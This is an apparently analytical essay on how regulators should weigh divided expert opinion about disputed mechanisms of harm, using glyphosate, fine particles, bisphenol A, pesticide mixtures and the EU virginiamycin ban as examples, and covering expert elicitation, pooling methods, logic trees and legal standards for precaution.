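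Borgert and 65 co-authors want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the editor identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviewers who saw those studies reached the same conclusion. They also report that EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. EPA similarly says that it does not rely directly on review articles and that the retraction does not affect its work.

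These are good reasons to think that the regulators' conclusions still hold, but poor reasons to reinstate the paper. Readers trusted the review because three outside scientists appeared to have examined the evidence and made up their own minds. If Monsanto wrote it, it was the company's opinion of its own product, even if every sentence was accurate. The retraction removes an apparently independent judgement but does not change the underlying experiments, so it matters mainly to regulators who counted favourable reviews instead of reading the experiments. Borgert and colleagues count a 2016 report by four "independent" expert panels in the review's favour. The journal that published that report later attached an expression of concern because its authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

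Critics of glyphosate have financial backers too. Borgert and colleagues object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns against industry, paid for Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes's 2025 study of the ghostwriting. Several of the editorial's own signatories work or have worked for Dow or for consultancies with industrial clients. Portier advised IARC's expert group on glyphosate and later worked for plaintiffs' lawyers. Public money is not neutral either, since the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has argued for years that glyphosate is dangerous and is now spending large sums on new research, as Borst (2026) reports in *RFK Jr. pouring 'huge amounts of money' into glyphosate studies*.

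A regulator who ignored everyone with a financial or political interest would have few experts left to consult, and would sometimes miss a good argument. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered this argument in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so if a hidden trait explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a trait. Answering Fisher's argument strengthened the case against cigarettes in a way that objecting to his fees could not have.

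Payment is a reason to examine an expert's work more closely, ask for the raw data and look for unpublished studies, but it does not show that the expert is wrong. Hidden payment is worse than open payment because readers do not know that they need to make these checks.

### Which experts, and how many

Borgert and colleagues also complain that neither Kaurov nor Oreskes is a toxicologist. But Kaurov and Oreskes were studying who wrote a paper and how it was used afterwards, which a historian is well qualified to do. The objection would be fair if they had tried to work out whether glyphosate causes tumours. Whether someone is an expert depends on the link in question. A specialist in how glyphosate affects plants may know little about lymphoma, and an epidemiologist who studies lymphoma in farmers may be a poor judge of DNA tests.

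Researchers tend to choose subjects they think are important. If most people who doubt the disputed link study something else, those who work on it will believe in it more than equally able outsiders who looked at the same evidence. A regulator can correct for this by also asking scientists from neighbouring fields to read the evidence and give an opinion.

Counting the experts on each side is also harder than it looks. EPA names eight other bodies that share its view of glyphosate. Three of them, EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and a German federal institute, took part in the same European process, and manufacturers give regulators around the world many of the same studies. Agreement among these eight bodies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight groups that had each gathered their own evidence. On IARC's side, 17 scientists made up the working group and more than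 90 signed a letter objecting to EFSA's conclusion, but people who sign letters are not a random sample of experts.

Even an accurate count of the experts on each side can't settle who is right. John Snow was in a small minority when he correctly argued that contaminated water spread cholera, and a regulator who dismissed small minorities would have left the Broad Street pump in use. The count is more useful for deciding how closely to examine the dissenters' case. If two specialists in a hundred reject a mechanism, the regulator should find out why, and if thirty do, neither side can reasonably call its view settled.

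By these tests the dispute over glyphosate is real, though narrower than the opposing headlines suggest. Competent people on both sides have closely examined much of the same evidence and still disagree about whether the rodent tumours are due to chance and whether pure glyphosate damages DNA. PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (5 December 2026) describes researchers as still divided.

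### Glyphosate in US courts and agencies

EPA found in 2020 that glyphosate posed no risk to human health when people used it as directed. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down that part of its decision, partly because EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer. The agency withdrew the decision in September 2022, but says the withdrawal does not make its scientific findings wrong.

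On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in a case brought by John Durnell, a Missouri man who developed cancer after two decades of exposure to Roundup. News From The States reported that a state court had awarded Durnell $1.25 million. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal pesticide law bars claims over a missing cancer warning if EPA has approved the label without one. The justices decided who controls the label, so the ruling is not evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer. It does make EPA's scientific judgement more important, because juries can no longer penalise a company for leaving off a warning that EPA did not require.

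EPA is revising that judgement. In August 2026 it expected to finish a new health assessment by the end of the year, but a month later Neeley reported that it was due in early 2027. On 22 September EPA agreed to share research with the health department, while keeping sole authority over whether glyphosate stays on the market.

The health department had already asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to review the cancer evidence. In November 2026 the institute's researchers released three papers, concluding that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, presents the papers as confirmation of IARC's view in its press release *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Health Nerd thinks the findings match EPA's view, and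 quotes the papers' statement that the differences between human studies mean "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out".

Both readings are possible because IARC uses very similar words to define "limited" evidence in people, the rating it gave glyphosate in 2015. Depending on what they are looking for, readers will see either a failure to find proof or a warning. The institute could have made its position clearer. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* says the institute originally planned to rate the strength of the evidence for cancer, but dropped that step when it decided to publish the reviews in journals.

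### How much evidence is enough

Honest experts can look at the same data, agree on how strong the evidence is, and still disagree about whether to call a chemical a carcinogen. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

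The agencies that assess glyphosate face different consequences if they are wrong. IARC identifies hazards for others to investigate and does not regulate. In the EU, a pesticide that officials classify as a known or presumed human carcinogen generally loses its approval. A European assessor could therefore reasonably want stronger evidence than IARC before calling glyphosate a carcinogen, even if both thought it equally likely to cause cancer. An assessor who worried more about farm workers' health than about farmers' costs might accept weaker evidence.

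Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Pathologists who count more of the borderline slides as tumours will miss fewer real cancers but raise more false alarms. Assessors make a similar choice when they pick a statistical test for the kidney tumours in Monsanto's mice.

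The standard reply comes from Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let officials, who answer to the public, decide what to do. An expert who thinks there is a 20% chance that glyphosate causes cancer can say so without deciding whether 20% justifies the word "probably".

Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% must still accept that 20% is the right figure. This is true but less serious than it sounds, because an expert can give a range, and a small error in a probability usually matters less than a wrong verdict. Douglas's objection is harder to answer. A pathologist's decision about how to count borderline slides affects every probability later calculated from them, and an official who sees only the final figure cannot remove that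 effect.

Jeffrey's division of labour still suits regulators better, provided experts also disclose the choices that most affect their figures. For the mice, they would report the results of both statistical tests and say how much their probability estimate would change if they relied on the other test. An official could then see whether two experts disagree about glyphosate itself or only about which mistake would be worse.

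## Asking experts whether the mechanism exists

A regulator who knows which step experts dispute can ask each expert how likely that step is to be real, and why. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this, in which experts give their judgements as probabilities. These probabilities only record how experts interpret the existing evidence, but they are harder to misread than a phrase such as "may be a human carcinogen", which both sides of the glyphosate dispute took as support for their position.

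The regulator needs separate answers about whether the mechanism is real and, if it is, how large the effect would be. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a chemical kills 100 people a year and a 70% chance that it kills nobody. If the regulator asked for a single best estimate of yearly deaths, the toxicologist could reasonably answer zero (the most likely number), 30 (the average) or 100 (the number if the mechanism is real). A colleague who was certain that the chemical kills 30 people a year would answer 30. If the toxicologist gave the same answer, the regulator could not tell their views apart, although an experiment on the mechanism might change only the toxicologist's answer.

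### How an elicitation runs

EPA commissioned one of the best-documented examples, on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across. In EPA's studies of the Clean Air Act, avoided early deaths made up 85–95% of the monetary benefits, so the estimates depended heavily on whether particles kill people. In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that EPA formally ask experts for probabilities where data were limited or conflicting. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment* (2006) describes how the consultancy did this with 12 experts.

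The consultancy let other scientists choose most of the panel. It ranked authors by how much they had published on particle pollution and health, and asked the top 32 to nominate ten people each. This produced nine experts, mostly epidemiologists. To add more toxicologists and physicians, EPA obtained a second list from the Health Effects Institute, a research body, and the consultancy approached people on it in random order until three had agreed. Eight of the final 12 had been among the 32 nominators. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it probably tilted the panel towards scientists who believed in a causal link. All six specialists who reviewed the study for EPA praised it, though two wanted a sceptic on the panel (Mansfield and Patil, 2006, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*).

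Industrial Economics sent all 12 experts a disc with more than 150 papers, so that any disagreement would be about what the evidence means rather than the result of having read different papers. Nine of them took part in at least some of a one-day workshop. On each main topic, one expert presented the evidence and two others discussed its strengths and weaknesses. The experts also practised giving probabilities.

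Wording the questions took longer than anything else. A good question is one that an all-knowing person could answer without asking what it means. "Are fine particles dangerous?" fails this test because it doesn't specify how many particles or to whom they are dangerous. The study's main question comes much closer to passing: by what percentage would yearly deaths among US adults fall if the average level of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre of air?

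The team worked on its questions for 16 months and still had trouble with one that looked simpler, whether particles cause deaths at all. Some experts asked at what concentration. One thought it highly likely that particles cause some deaths, but very unlikely that they cause all the deaths researchers ascribe to them. Another pointed out that giving "no effect" a 5% probability means saying there is a 5% chance that not even a tiny effect exists. This persuaded a colleague to raise a 95% probability of causation to 99%. A question about whether an effect exists therefore has to state the smallest effect that would count, because a regulator has no reason to care about a mechanism that kills one person a century.

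Each expert then gave judgements privately, in an interview that lasted about eight hours. One interviewer specialised in elicitation and the other in exposure to particles. They asked for the evidence behind each answer and for evidence that would support the opposite. To reduce anchoring, in which people tend to start from a published figure and adjust it too little, the interviewers tried to get the extremes of each range before the middle. Software turned the answers into a number of deaths, which experts could compare with the toll from smoking. Private interviews prevent one forceful person from dominating, and some research suggests that group discussion makes experts even more overconfident.

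In June 2006, after the experts had given their answers, the team showed them the whole panel's answers, with letters in place of names, and they argued about the differences for half a day. Nobody pressed them to agree. They could then revise their answers privately if they explained why in writing, and four did. One of them, Expert L, had been 99% sure that particles cause deaths, but cut this to 75% for air with less than 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, where there were few data.

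Some mechanisms don't justify this much work. In its 2024 reassessment of a flame retardant, *Update of the scientific opinion on tetrabromobisphenol A (TBBPA) and its derivatives in food*, EFSA had to judge whether the chemical causes cancer by damaging DNA. The evidence pointed clearly one way, so its experts agreed in a group discussion on how certain they were.

### Twelve answers about fine particles

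The table gives each expert's probability that fine particles cause deaths, with the range the expert thought plausible. The third column gives the expert's middle estimate of the percentage fall in yearly deaths for each microgram removed from air that starts with 18 micrograms per cubic metre. About 2.4 million Americans died each year at the time, so 1% is about 24,000 deaths.

| Expert | Probability of causation (range) | Fall in deaths per microgram | Doubt about causation |
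|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% (100%) | 1.1% | Built in |
| C | 99% (99%) | 1.2% | Built in |
| J | 99% (80–99%) | 0.9% | Built in |
| E | 99% (80–99%) | 2.0% | Separate |
| L | 99% (90–100%) | 1.0% | Separate |
| B | 98% (90–99%) | 1.2% | Separate |
| A | 95% (70–95.5%) | 1.6% | Built in |
| D | 95% (90–100%) | 0.9% | Separate |
| I | 95% (80–100%) | 1.3% | Separate |
| H | 90% (80–95%) | 0.7% | Built in |
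| G | 70% (60–80%) | 1.0% | Separate |
| K | 35% (5–50%) | 0.7% | Separate |

Experts G and K both argued that statistical associations in large populations were not enough to establish a cause, and both doubted that an important new experiment on mice applied to people breathing ordinary air. K also suspected that earlier studies had not fully allowed for smoking.

Five experts included their doubt about causation in their estimates of the effect's size. The other seven estimated the size assuming that particles do cause deaths, and gave their doubt separately. The interviewers combined these seven experts' two answers by simulation, drawing thousands of effect sizes from each expert's range. If an expert was 95% sure of causation, the simulation kept 95% of the draws and set the other 5% to zero.

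This made little difference for most of the panel but a large one for Expert K. K gave causation a 35% probability, so 65% of the draws are zero and K's median estimate falls from 0.7% to zero. The average is 0.35 × 0.7%, or about 0.25%. An analyst who used the new median would conclude that cleaner air saves nobody, and one who used the original 0.7% would ignore K's main objection. The average is the right figure for calculating expected benefits, but K thought the true figure was probably zero and otherwise likely to be around 0.7%.

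When the experts saw these combined results at the June workshop, several objected. Some feared that their estimates of the effect's size already reflected doubt about causation, so multiplying would count that doubt twice. One suggested that the two answers might not be independent, which would make multiplying them wrong. Industrial Economics left the combined results out of its report. Among the reviewers, David Stieb wanted the two answers kept apart, John Evans preferred a single answer, and Granger Morgan was unsure whether experts who included their doubt in the size estimate had understood what that meant.

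The worry about double counting is reasonable, but an expert's estimate of size need not be independent of the probability that the mechanism exists. Multiplying the two is valid if the size estimate assumes that the mechanism exists. Experts may not make that assumption, so an interviewer can check by asking the expert to imagine that a perfect experiment has just proved that particles kill, and then to estimate the size again. If the estimate goes up, the first one already included some doubt about the mechanism. Douglas Crawford-Brown, another reviewer, proposed a similar check, in which some experts would answer both ways and the team would compare the results.

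Expert K also thought there was an even chance of a threshold, a level below which particles don't raise anyone's risk of death. The other 11 experts did not include a threshold. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) quotes a panel of the agency's scientific advisers who fully supported a model without a threshold, because studies had found effects down to the lowest levels measured.

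### Bisphenol A and damage to DNA

EFSA used the same kind of two-part question in its 2023 assessment of bisphenol A, before it could set a daily limit. Some chemicals damage DNA by reacting with it directly, and regulators usually assume that no dose of such a chemical is completely safe. If the damage is indirect, for example through oxidative stress, there may be a safe dose. Bisphenol A had broken DNA strands in laboratory-grown cells, but studies in live animals gave inconsistent results.

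Lambré and colleagues put two questions to three experts. How likely is it that bisphenol A is a genotoxic hazard, meaning that it can damage DNA? And if it is, how likely is it that a direct mechanism is among the causes? The experts answered with ranges, and the assessors multiplied the two ranges together. Take an invented expert who answers 10–33% to the first question and 20–50% to the second:

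lower end: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

upper end: 0.33 × 0.50 = 0.165, or 16.5%

The panel concluded that a direct genotoxic hazard was "Unlikely to Very Unlikely", and that it could therefore set a limit. In EFSA's guidance on uncertainty, those words cover probabilities from 5% to 33%. At the upper end, there would be a one-in-three chance that bisphenol A damages DNA directly, which is less reassuring than the wording suggests. By comparison, EFSA was more than 90% certain that ten flame retardants either do not damage DNA in the living body or do so only indirectly, with a safe dose (*Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food*, 2024). Whether 67% certainty is enough to set a limit depends on how bad a mistake would be.

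Experts can also answer one of the two parts of the question much better than the other. In *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants in food* (2026), EFSA's panel was more than 95% certain that one flame retardant does not damage DNA. But the panel had too little evidence to identify a dose at which the chemical might begin to cause any other harm, and no data on how much of it people eat.

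### How probabilities halved the limit for bisphenol A

EFSA's extra safety factor of 2 was also based on elicited probabilities. Its assessors asked whether a harmful effect might begin below the 8.2 nanograms from which they had calculated the limit. They sorted the possible effects, other than damage to DNA, into 21 clusters, such as allergic lung inflammation. For each cluster, experts first gave the probability that at least one effect in it occurs in animals and is both relevant and harmful to people. Then, assuming such an effect exists, they predicted the lowest dose at which it would begin by building a bar chart of the doses they thought likely.

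An invented example with two clusters shows how the answers combine. Suppose an expert thinks the first cluster is 80% likely to contain a real harm and that, if it does, there is a 50% chance the harm begins below 8.2 nanograms. The probability that this cluster contains a harm below that dose is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. If the second cluster is 60% likely to contain a real harm, with the same 50% chance that it begins below 8.2 nanograms, the corresponding probability is 30%. If the clusters are independent, the chance that at least one contains a harm below that dose is 1 − 0.60 × 0.70, or 58%. Several uncertain mechanisms together can therefore make a limit look too lax, even if none would alone.

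At first, two or three specialists judged each cluster, and allergic lung inflammation accounted for almost the whole result. EFSA brought in more experts, and eventually 16 people judged both that cluster and the one containing Th17 cells, the immune cells on which EFSA based its limit. They disagreed substantially, and the 57–73% probability of a harm below 8.2 nanograms was the average of their answers. A starting point for a safe limit should not be more likely than not to be too high, so the panel halved that figure, which it judged made the odds even.

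The procedure was careful, but it did not ask separately about the link that EFSA and EMA dispute, which is whether a rise in Th17 cells leads to disease. The first question combined whether an effect occurs in animals, whether it is relevant to people and whether it is harmful. Two experts could both answer 40% even if one was sure that the cell count rises but doubted that this matters, and the other doubted the rise but thought it would be serious. If the experts had given a separate probability for the disputed link, EMA could have seen how far its view differed from theirs. The panel also considered whether to add a further safety factor because a cell count is not itself a disease, but did not quantify this because it lacked data and guidance.

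### Pesticides that may not cause the effect

EFSA faces a similar problem when it estimates the combined risk from pesticides that harm the same organ. It first groups the pesticides that may cause the harm. Crivellente, Hernández-Jerez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Specific effects on the thyroid* that a pesticide generally qualifies for the thyroid group if a single regulatory study finds one relevant change in the tissue. Because so little evidence is required, some pesticides in the group may not cause the effect at all. Experts therefore judge the probability that a substance belongs there. They consider, for example, whether its mode of action is known, whether the damage progresses, whether other species show it and whether thyroid hormones also change. A few pesticides usually account for most of the risk, so EFSA asks for probabilities only for those.

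These probabilities can then go into a simulation of people's diets. EFSA expresses risk as a margin of exposure, which is the dose that had no effect in animals divided by the dose that people consume. EU officials want a combined margin of at least 100, even for people with very high exposure. Suppose a diet contains two pesticides, each with a margin of 160 on its own. Experts are certain that one causes the effect but only 60% sure that the other does. If both do, their combined margin is 80. A computer can run the calculation thousands of times, counting both pesticides in 60% of the runs and only the certain one in the rest. The margin is 80 in 60% of runs and 160 in 40%, so the diet has a 60% chance of falling short of 100.

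An analyst who counted only 60% of the exposure to the doubtful pesticide to save time would get the wrong combined margin, whether or not that pesticide causes the effect. The margin would be exactly 100, and the diet would pass.

*Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (Anagnostopoulos, Anastassiadou and colleagues, 2022) assessed pesticides that might cause malformations of the skull and face in unborn children. For skeletal malformations, the first estimates of the combined margin ranged from 73.5 for women in Ireland to 298 for women in Latvia. Experts then judged the effect of 40 sources of uncertainty, some of which made the estimates too high and others too low. They were then more than 90% certain that the Irish margin was above 100, despite the lower first estimate.

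One fungicide, folpet, contributed most to these estimates because of its residues in wine. Doubt about whether folpet causes such malformations could therefore matter more than doubt about the other 38 substances combined. The final 90% also combines doubts about mechanisms with doubts about what people eat and drink. A regulator would benefit from asking about the two separately, because a toxicology study could settle the first and a dietary survey the second.

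### Weighting experts by their track record

When experts disagree, it seems sensible to give more weight to those who have been right before. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, they give a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain it about nine times in ten. If only four of ten ranges do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly in only about one in 7,000 such tests. Cooke's full method also checks how often the true value falls in different parts of each range.

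An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also rewards narrow ones. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a precision score, and experts with very poor calibration can end up with zero weight.

Testing experts works best when the test questions resemble the real one. Industrial Economics cites a study in which exposure experts predicted benzene levels in the air of one US region and were fairly well calibrated. It would be reasonable to trust such experts more on how much of a pollutant people breathe, and perhaps on the size of an effect that everyone agrees exists.

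Experts' scores on test questions would be much less useful for judging their views on whether an untested mechanism exists. An expert can do well on questions about benzene by knowing how measurements usually vary, but nobody has measurements of an unobserved step. Old disputes about mechanisms would be a closer test, but specialists already know how they ended. Learning whether one mechanism is real also reveals little about anyone's skill. If it is real, an expert who gave it a 90% chance looks better than one who gave it 2%, but things with a 2% chance do happen, and there may be no second case to check. Forecasts about AI catastrophe raise the same difficulty. Industrial Economics decided against test questions for a more practical reason. It doubted it could find any that were equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists.

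A more relevant test would be to ask experts to predict the results of studies of the disputed link. If a laboratory were to repeat the mouse experiment behind EFSA's limit for bisphenol A, each expert could first estimate how likely the Th17 count was to rise and how likely the mice were to develop inflammation. This would produce only a few predictions to score, but they would concern the disputed mechanism.

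### Combining the answers of a divided panel

Suppose half of a panel thinks a mechanism is 90% likely to be real and the other half thinks it is 2% likely. The simplest way to pool their answers is to take the arithmetic mean, which is 46%. Another is to turn each probability into odds, take the geometric mean and convert the result back:

90% is odds of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

2% is odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204

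√(9 × 0.0204) ≈ 0.43, and 0.43 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 30%

The arithmetic mean of the panel's estimates is 46% and the geometric mean is 30%, though nobody on the panel thinks the probability is either figure. The choice of mean could still decide the policy. If a restriction is worthwhile only when the mechanism is more than 40% likely to be real, it would be justified under the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean.

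The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if the mechanism is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by ten, so the believers move from 90% to about 99% and the sceptics from 2% to about 17%. The arithmetic mean of their new views is 58%. But an official who averaged their original views to get 46%, then applied Bayes' rule to that number, would get 89%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 81% whether the official averages before or after updating.

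This consistency is an advantage, but the geometric mean has a serious weakness because one person who claims certainty can override everyone else. Expert F was 100% sure that fine particles cause deaths. A probability of 100% means infinite odds, so the panel's geometric mean would also be 100%, despite Expert K's 35%. The arithmetic mean of the 12 answers is about 90%.

The main argument for pooling is that officials have to make one decision. If they receive 12 probabilities and no method for combining them, they will combine them informally, perhaps by trusting whoever sounded most confident. A formula at least makes the weights visible. Averages of several people's estimates also tend to be more accurate than most individual estimates, because some of the errors cancel.

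Averaging experts' estimates is hard to justify when they disagree about a mechanism. It makes sense when ten people guess the weight of an ox, because some guess too high and others too low, and the truth probably lies between them. But a mechanism either exists or doesn't, and when two camps reason from incompatible theories, there is no reason to think a number halfway between their estimates is better founded than either. In *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), David Keith argued that combining them is rarely appropriate in policy analysis. He pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Granger Morgan came to a similar conclusion in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). When experts have very different ideas of how the world works, Morgan recommended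 carrying each view through the analysis separately to see whether the disagreement matters.

Pooling the experts' estimates often does not affect the decision. If a cheap precaution is worth taking when the mechanism is 1% likely to be real, both halves of the divided panel should support it. They should both reject a measure that makes sense only above 95%. Pooling matters only when the threshold for acting falls between the two groups' estimates, which is also where the pooled result depends most on the method and the panel's membership. If the panel had eight believers and four sceptics, for example, the arithmetic mean would be 61%. Industrial Economics chose its experts to cover the range of respected opinion, not to match the number of scientists who hold each view, and this was one reason it published their answers separately.

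It did pool the estimates of avoided deaths once, as a check, and found that leaving out any one expert changed the result by no more than 8%. Pooling is easier to defend here, where ten of the 12 experts were at least 90% sure of the mechanism and differed mainly about the size of its effect.

### Logic trees

Engineers who design dams and nuclear plants use logic trees to account for rival theories about earthquakes without hiding the disagreement. Seismologists may disagree about which faults are active, how large an earthquake each could produce and how strongly the ground would shake. Analysts draw these possibilities as branches, give each a weight and calculate the hazard separately along every path.

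For example, suppose geologists disagree about whether a fault near a dam is still active. If it is, the chance of damaging shaking is 1 in 500 each year. If it isn't, the chance is 1 in 10,000, from more distant earthquakes. With a weight of 30% on an active fault, the average is 0.30 × 0.002 + 0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00067, or about 1 in 1,500. The analyst reports this average along with the result for each branch. An engineer who thinks the fault is only 5% likely to be active can change the weight and get about 1 in 5,100 without repeating any of the seismology.

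The average can still mislead when read alone. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. One of its five experts on ground shaking favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, which raised the average considerably. In 1997 a committee sponsored by US nuclear regulators, the Department of Energy and the power industry recommended that experts evaluate all the defensible models, rather than defend their own, and choose weights that represent the views of the informed scientific community.

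A logic tree for a disputed chemical would begin with two branches, one where the mechanism is real and one where it isn't, and only the first would include estimates of the mechanism's effect. For the divided panel, the analyst would show the results twice, once with a weight of 90% on the first branch and once with 2%. But the tree can include only mechanisms that someone has thought of, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

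## Finding out what the law allows when experts are split

A regulator who has collected a divided panel's probabilities still needs legal power to act on them. Statutes rarely specify how probable a hazard must be before an agency may act, so judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough, whether a regulator may side with a minority of experts, and what the regulator must do afterwards. Judges check that the regulator had some evidence, considered the rest and gave reasons, but they almost never decide which experts are right. Two agencies could therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

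### Virginiamycin and the European Union

Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) sets the EU's general rule for food. If an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures while they wait for better information. They must keep the measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

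The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires a preliminary scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern before officials act as a precaution. It says officials should also consider a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. When officials act as a precaution, they can decide case by case to make the producer prove that there is no danger.

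Neither text settles how weak the evidence can be. The leading answer comes from a case about an antibiotic in animal feed.

For decades, farmers had mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed because treated animals grow faster on less food. One of these drugs was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class that includes a drug for treating people with infections that resist the antibiotic vancomycin. Some scientists feared that virginiamycin would breed resistant bacteria in farm animals, that people would swallow these bacteria with their meat, and that the resistance genes would then spread to bacteria that make people ill. Pfizer accepted that resistant bacteria could move from animals to people and that bacteria could exchange the genes in a laboratory, but it disputed that this explained the resistance found in people.

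Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in early 1998, but conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. That July, the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition examined Denmark's evidence and found no immediate risk to public health there. The committee shared Denmark's concern but wanted figures on how much resistance was spreading before anyone judged the risk. It expected no harm in the time needed to collect them, and thought that monitoring would reveal any significant rise in resistance. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway. It called the ban on virginiamycin an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research, but Pfizer challenged the ban in court.

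The Council's evidence was suggestive, but every piece of it had a flaw. A Dutch farmer carried resistant gut bacteria, but nobody could show that they came from animals. In one laboratory experiment, bacteria exchanged resistance genes, but the researchers had used the same strain as donor and recipient, which made an exchange more likely. Another experiment found transfer in live rats, but the rats lacked normal gut bacteria. British researchers found streptogramin resistance in bacteria from raw chickens and from one hospital patient. This finding rested on four samples, but it was the most telling result because Britain had not yet licensed any streptogramin for patients, while its farmers used virginiamycin widely. Pfizer's preferred explanation, that doctors overuse antibiotics, could not easily account for it.

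Pfizer replied that farmers had used virginiamycin for more than thirty years without one known case of an animal infecting a patient with resistant *Enterococcus faecium*, the bacterium at issue. That record was weak evidence in countries where doctors hardly used streptogramins, since they had little reason to notice resistance. It was better evidence in France, where doctors had prescribed a streptogramin for years and the drugs still worked well.

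Pfizer said in court that a ban would be justified by the first infection, the first proof of colonisation or the first proof of transfer to a person. Experts on both sides agreed that such proof was practically impossible to get. *E. faecium* lives on vegetables and fish as well as in livestock, so nobody could trace a sample to its source. The Council's expert, Patrice Courvalin, added that nobody could observe two bacteria exchanging genes in a natural gut.

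In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (September 2002), the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that both Pfizer and the scientific committee had misunderstood the precautionary principle. Officials did not have to wait for a full risk assessment or for someone to fall ill, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (English text quoted in Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). Nobody can prove that an additive carries no risk, so officials who could act on a bare possibility could ban any additive. They need adequate evidence of the risk in the data available when they act. Above that minimum, they decide how much risk society should accept, and the court allowed them more caution here because antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible.

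The judgment is more convincing on when a regulator may act than on how much evidence it needs. Pfizer wanted proof that would have required either an observation nobody could make or the injury the ban was supposed to prevent. But the court did not say how much support is "adequate". It cited several recent studies, including work on vancomycin resistance in places where farmers used a related drug, and found no obvious error in the Council's conclusion. A regulator can infer that evidence about a close relative of the suspected hazard counts, and that some evidence for each link in the causal chain is enough even if nobody has observed the whole chain.

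### Departing from the scientific committee

The judges rejected the Council's argument that nothing the committee wrote could influence its position. Officials may depart from their committee's conclusion, but they must explain why, and their reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the committee's opinion. They can obtain a second opinion or rely on other evidence of equal strength. They can also accept part of the committee's analysis and draw a different conclusion from it, as the Council had done.

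The court also reasoned that committee members, unlike the Commission, have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities", so they can estimate a risk but cannot decide whether people should have to bear it. Segnana agrees with this division and notes that the court was stricter about procedure than about the conclusions officials reach. The committee had dismissed the rat experiment by stating that it added nothing new. The court held that this was not a scientific opinion, because it gave no reasons. Despite its strictness about procedure, the court excused the Council from asking again because the Council already knew enough to interpret the study.

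In a companion case, the court also upheld a ban on bacitracin zinc, another feed antibiotic, even though the Council had not asked the committee about the drug. It did so because officials already had evidence about antibiotics of the same class (the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002)).

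*Pfizer* is less useful to experts who disagree with the committee that officials follow. When the European Commission banned bisphenol A, it was following its scientific adviser, EFSA, so the special duty to explain a departure from its adviser's opinion did not apply. Answering EMA's and BfR's objections would still have been sensible, since officials must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially.

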